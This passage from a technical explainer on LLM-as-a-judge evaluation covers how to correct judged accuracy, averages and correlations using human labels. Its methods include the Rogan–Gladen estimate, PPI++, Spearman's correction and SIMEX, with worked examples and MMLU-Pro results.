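The Alternative Annotator Test handles disagreement by comparing the judge with individual people instead of a label assumed to be perfect. When people disagree a lot, a judge is less likely to pass. Calderon and colleagues consider this useful because it can reveal unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators. But they also prove that when the labels are categories, a judge that always gives the majority label is optimal under their test. If most annotators believe a common myth, a judge that correctly rejects it will do worse than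 one that accepts it. This problem, which tests with planted errors avoid, matters more for fidelity than for questions of taste because the majority can be wrong about fidelity.

### Counting hallucinations independently

To show that a judge's scores correlate with hallucinations, people must count the false statements themselves, even if the judge agrees well with human labels on single answers. If the judge also supplied the counts, its remaining mistakes could affect both sides of the correlation, the scores and the counts. The people counting must not see the judge's scores or its list of errors, and they must apply the same rules about hedges and reported mistakes to every model.

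Human checkers need to read whole answers, because checking only the statements that the judge flagged would not reveal the false ones it missed. In the earlier example, models P and Q each made 100 false statements, and the judge found 80 of P's and 30 of Q's. A person who checked only those 110 statements would confirm that all of them were false, so the judge's precision would look perfect, even though its scores made Q appear far more truthful than P. A person who read the whole answers would also find the 20 false statements that the judge missed in P's answers and the 70 that it missed in Q's.

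For the eight-model benchmark, two people could each check every model's answers to the same 25 questions. That is 400 checks, or about 33 hours at five minutes each. At the rates in the original table, they would each expect to find about 6 false statements in A's answers, 7 in C's and 20 in H's. This would be enough to distinguish A from H, but not A from C. Comparing the two people's counts would also show how reliable the counts are. Any overall human scores should come from someone else, because the halo effect can link two ratings by the same person.

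The makers could then correlate the judge's scores with the human counts, both across models and among each model's answers, and compare the results with the correlations between the scores and the judge's own counts for the same answers. If the judge's own counts give a much stronger correlation, shared error is a likely reason, though noise in the human counts could also explain part of the gap. A claim about logical soundness needs a separate comparison with the human reasoning labels, because an argument can be invalid even if every statement in it is true.

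## Correcting scores and correlations with human labels

If people have labelled some of a benchmark's answers, the benchmark's makers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust the results. They can correct an accuracy or an average score under fairly clear assumptions. A correlation between scores and hallucination counts is harder to correct, because random errors distort it differently from errors that the scores and counts share.

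### Recovering accuracy from the pass rate

Suppose a judge only passes or fails each answer. If θ is the share of answers that are truly correct, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, then its pass rate p, called judged accuracy earlier, is:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

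θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, J is 0.6. A model with 90% accuracy then gets a pass rate of 84%, and one with 50% accuracy gets 60%. The formula recovers the true accuracies: (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.90 and (0.60 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.50. The gap between the two models is 40 points in accuracy but only 24 points in raw pass rate. The raw pass rate equals the true accuracy only for a model with 75% accuracy, because the judge then fails as many correct answers as it passes incorrect ones.

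In practice, people have to label some answers to estimate q₁ and q₀, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate when the judge grades n answers and people separately label m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect ones:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of the estimate. Grading more answers reduces only the first term. A weak judge makes every term larger. If J falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the variance is multiplied by nine even if the numerator stays the same.

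Lee and colleagues give an example with the same q₁ and q₀ and unlimited judged answers, in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. This case is unusually easy because the judge passes 30% of the answers, the same share it would pass if every answer were wrong. The estimated accuracy is therefore 0, and they cut off the part of the interval below 0. For a model with 50% accuracy, the variance formula gives a width of about 0.18 with 200 labels split equally between correct and incorrect answers. Getting below 0.1 would take about 640 labels.

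An unequal split can help. Lee and colleagues show that the interval is narrowest when, approximately:

m₀/m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]

They suggest labelling a pilot set of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers to get rough values of q₀ and q₁, then using this ratio to divide the remaining labels. For the model with 90% accuracy, splitting 200 labels into about 150 correct and 50 incorrect answers would narrow the interval from 0.18 to 0.15. However, nobody knows which answers are incorrect before labelling them, so with 10% of the answers wrong, people would have to check about 500 to find 50 incorrect ones, unless they already had a labelled collection.

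### Starting from the human average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a judge's average without estimating q₁ or q₀. People label a random sample of the answers, and researchers subtract the judge's average error on that sample from its average on the rest. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge influences the result:

estimate = human average on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

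If the judge gives the other answers lower scores, the labelled sample probably contained better answers than usual, so the estimate moves down. With λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI. The most precise estimate comes from:

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + r) × Var(judge)]

where r is the number of labelled answers divided by the number of unlabelled ones.

The same formulas work for scores from 0 to 10. Suppose people score 50 of a model's 200 answers, and their scores average 7.9. The judge's scores average 8.6 on those 50 answers and 8.4 on the other 150. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 2 for the human scores and 1.5 for the judge's, and that the correlation between them is 0.6. Then λ is 0.6, and the estimate is 7.9 + 0.6 × (8.4 − 8.6) = 7.78. On the labelled answers, the judge's average is 0.7 points higher than the human average, but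 this bias cancels out. The estimate is about as precise as the average of 68 human scores would be without a judge.

The next table shows the width of the 95% interval for three ways to use 200 randomly chosen human labels, assuming the same pass/fail judge (q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.7) and unlimited judged answers.

| Method | True accuracy 50% | True accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.14 | 0.08 |
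| Rogan–Gladen | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| PPI++ | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the original PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged Claude Opus 4 against three other models, and they used a random 10% of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen.

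Even the PPI++ intervals gained little information from the judges, because the judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, and the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from those votes alone.

PPI++ treats each one-point step in the judge's score as an equal improvement. If a step from 9 to 10 reflects a much bigger improvement than one from 5 to 6, the estimate stays unbiased but the confidence interval is wider than it needs to be. In simulations, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals by estimating the average true score separately for each score the judge gave.

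Rogan–Gladen also extends to more than two grades, but it needs the probability of every possible mistake. For whole-number scores from 0 to 10, that means 110 probabilities. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-grade scale with 1,000 items, 200 labels and a judge that avoided extreme grades. The judge put about 312 items in the "weak accept" category, where 250 belonged, and the correction reduced this to about 265. But the corrected figure varied about five times as much between simulations as the uncorrected one.

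### When the labels come from other answers

PPI++ assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under test. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labelled answers as on those under test, so it can work with labels from an easier or harder set.

Suppose a benchmark's makers assess a new model that is 90% accurate, using human labels for answers from an old model that was 50% accurate. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 0.90. PPI gives 0.84 + (0.50 − 0.60) = 0.74, and PPI++ with the best weight for the old answers gives 0.65. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

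Error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's, because judges often treat models differently. In the earlier example, the judge passed 74% of model A's answers and 80% of model B's, although their true accuracies were 80% and 75%. Rogan–Gladen recovers the true accuracies when it uses separate error rates for each model. With pooled rates, it puts A about 10 points behind B, which is worse than the 6-point gap in the raw results.

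When two models share q₀ and q₁, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by J. J is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so the correction enlarges a raw difference even when its sign is wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ can't avoid this problem. When PPI++ uses one model's labels to assess another, it is unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which makes it the same as Rogan–Gladen.

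### Two models on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler tested these corrections on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, using the answer key in place of human labels. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, assessed whether reasoning by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B led to the correct answer, without seeing the final answer letter. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

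In biology, Gemma was the more accurate model on the test questions, but Mistral Large passed more of Qwen's answers.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.699 | 0.826 |
| Sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| Youden's J | 0.094 | 0.382 |

The judge rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Some of these rejections may have been justified, because the judge assessed the reasoning while the answer key covers only the final letter. They still count as errors here, since the aim was to estimate accuracy.

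The next table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's lead, which was really +0.048.

| Method | Labelled answers | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | 0 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 239 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 478 | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate labels | about 239 | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |
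| PPI++, separate labels | 478 | +0.142 | +0.090 to +0.195 |

The shared correction divided the raw difference by Qwen's J (−0.127/0.382 ≈ −0.33) and so made the wrong result more than twice as large. Fiedler gives a formula for the error this causes in Gemma's estimated accuracy, where Δ means Gemma's value minus Qwen's:

error = [θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀] / J of Qwen

For these figures the bias is about −0.46, which accounts for most of the gap between the estimate of 0.244 and the true value of 0.766. Using separate error rates removed this bias, but Gemma's interval ran from 0 to 1 because its J was so close to 0.

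PPI++ got the sign right because it started from the correct labels for each model. Because J was so small, λ for Gemma was also close to 0, so the estimate stayed near the labelled average, which was unrepresentative. The published error rates are consistent with a calibration set in which Gemma got 193 of 239 questions right and Qwen got 163, a lead of 0.126. By chance, this lead was much larger than Gemma's lead on the test questions, and the judge was too weak to correct for it. For Qwen, the adjustment even moved the estimate slightly in the wrong direction.

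Fiedler treats the overshoot as a sign that no method is safe when J is this low. That is fair, but the test is slightly too strict for PPI++, whose interval is meant to cover the lead on questions of this kind in general, not only on the test questions. Across all 717 questions the lead was about 0.07. The interval from the smaller set of labels includes that value, but the interval from the larger set still does not.

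To spot such problems in advance, Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. In biology the difference was −0.289 (interval −0.456 to −0.125), a clear sign that the models should not share error rates. In mathematics the difference was −0.119 and its interval included 0, but sharing still failed. The shared correction estimated the lead at −0.089, with an interval that excluded 0, when the true lead was +0.003. PPI++ estimated it at −0.009.

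Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have helped. In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 0.060 lower for Gemma than for Qwen, and the interval for that difference excluded 0. J can be the same for two models even when the judge's sensitivity differs between them. Suppose both models have 80% accuracy, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for one, and 0.8 and 0.8 for the other. J is 0.6 for both, but the judge passes 78% of the first model's answers and 68% of the second's. Applying the same correction to both would make their estimated accuracies differ by 17 points.

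The raw difference between two models' pass rates can be nearly right even when both pass rates are far too high. When Mistral Large judged answers to law questions, Gemma's pass rate was 0.025 higher than the other model's, close to the true difference of 0.026. The judge had passed about 70% of each model's answers when only about a third were correct, and the two errors happened to cancel.

### Spearman's correction for correlations

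Spearman's correction undoes the weakening that random errors cause. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R_S × R_H)

Spearman's correction assumes that errors in the scores are unrelated to errors in the counts. In an earlier example with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, shared error happened to offset random error, so the observed correlation equalled the true one, −0.60. Applying the correction there gives −0.60/√0.56 ≈ −0.80, which overstates the strength of the correlation.

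If researchers know the correlation between the errors, r_e, they can remove the shared part first:

corrected correlation = [observed correlation − r_e × √((1 − R_S)(1 − R_H))] / √(R_S × R_H)

In the example, r_e is −0.6, and this gives the correct −0.60. But repeated runs of the judge can't reveal r_e, because the judge may make the same mistake every time. Estimating r_e requires human scores and counts for the same answers, and anyone with enough of those can study the human data directly.

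The correction can produce impossible values. Even with perfect counts, the invented benchmark's −0.94 would become −0.94/√0.74 ≈ −1.09.

The correction also widens the confidence interval. An observed correlation of −0.60 across eight models has an interval from about −0.92 to +0.18. Dividing by 0.75 changes the correlation to −0.80 and the interval to about −1.23 to +0.24. The corrected correlation looks stronger, but the evidence for it is no better.

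### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) corrects for random error in more complicated analyses, such as regressions with several predictors. Researchers add extra noise to the measurements, see how the result changes, and extend the trend backwards to estimate the result with no error.

Suppose the true slope between two quantities is 1, and the predictor has a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1. The error reduces the observed slope to 4/5 = 0.80. Adding noise with a variance of 1 lowers it to 4/6 ≈ 0.67, and adding noise with a variance of 2 instead lowers it to 4/7 ≈ 0.57. Removing the original error corresponds to an added variance of −1. Extending a straight line through the first two points to −1 gives a slope of 0.93, and extending a quadratic curve through all three gives 0.97. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of curve and on knowing the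 size of the original error.

*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) used SIMEX in a study of research interviews. GPT-5.4 rated 16,940 answers from 343 interviews on seven qualities, such as clarity and relevance to the study's research questions. It also rated how likely each answer was to have contributed to the published findings. A regression then tested which of these qualities and three computed measures, such as length, predicted that contribution. Relevance to a research question was by far the strongest predictor, and clarity had almost no effect.

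GPT-5.4 agreed least with people on clarity (Krippendorff's α = 0.61), so noise in its ratings might have hidden a real effect. Ivey and colleagues therefore added further noise to the ratings of each quality, based on that quality's α, and extrapolated back to estimate the effects without noise. Relevance remained the strongest predictor and clarity remained insignificant. Three small effects lost significance: relevance to the immediate question, spontaneity, and how well an answer could be understood out of context.

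This is reasonable evidence that random error did not hide a large effect of clarity. It is weaker evidence for the effect of relevance, because GPT-5.4 supplied both the relevance ratings and the outcome. If it overrated both for some answers, the link between them would look too strong, and SIMEX would not remove the excess because the noise it adds is not shared between the two. The researchers got similar results with Gemini 3.1 Pro and with reworded prompts, but each rerun seems to have taken both measures from the same judge. Using one model for relevance and another for the outcome would be a better test.

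### Estimating the relationship from labelled answers

If people independently count the false statements in a random sample of answers, the judge's mistakes affect only its scores, so nobody has to measure the shared error.

The judge's own counts can still add precision. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend PPI++ to regression slopes, where the estimate is approximately:

slope = human slope on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's slope on the other answers − judge's slope on the labelled answers)

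Here the human slope is the change in the human count for each extra point of score, and the judge's slope is the change in the judge's count. Suppose people label 200 answers and their count falls by 0.20 per point. The judge's count falls by 0.35 per point on the same answers and by 0.33 on the other 1,400. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is −0.20 + 0.5 × (−0.33 + 0.35) = −0.19. Shared error makes the judge's slopes too steep in both sets, so it largely cancels.

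This slope describes individual answers. To measure the relationship across models, people need to check answers from every model. If they check only some of each model's answers, the human counts will be noisy and the correlation will be too weak. Spearman's correction is more suitable here because independent human counts don't share the judge's mistakes. If the judge's scores correlate at −0.50 with human counts whose reliability is 0.7, their correlation with perfect counts would be about −0.50/√0.7 ≈ −0.60. This deliberately corrects only the human counts, because the question is how well the published scores track hallucinations.

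### When human labels alone are better

Rogan–Gladen often gives a less precise estimate of a model's accuracy than using the same labels directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worthwhile, assuming unlimited judged answers and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity. Both must be at least about 0.85, which means a J of at least about 0.71, even for a model with 50% accuracy, the most favourable case. If both are 0.90, the correction is more precise only for models with an accuracy between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

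In large samples, PPI++ is at least as precise as human labels alone, but it can only modestly reduce the number of labels needed. Halving that number requires a correlation of about 0.71 between the judge's scores and the human ones, even with unlimited judged answers. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in the paper's experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for a new model that is better than any available judge.

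The gain is even smaller on a small benchmark. If people label 100 of a model's 200 answers and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with their labels, PPI++ gives an estimate about as precise as 122 labels would give alone. One person could label the other 100 answers in about eight hours, at five minutes each, which would make the correction unnecessary.

Checking whether a particular answer is right also requires a human label, because these methods correct only averages and relationships. A corrected average of 7.78, for example, doesn't show which answers the judge scored too high.
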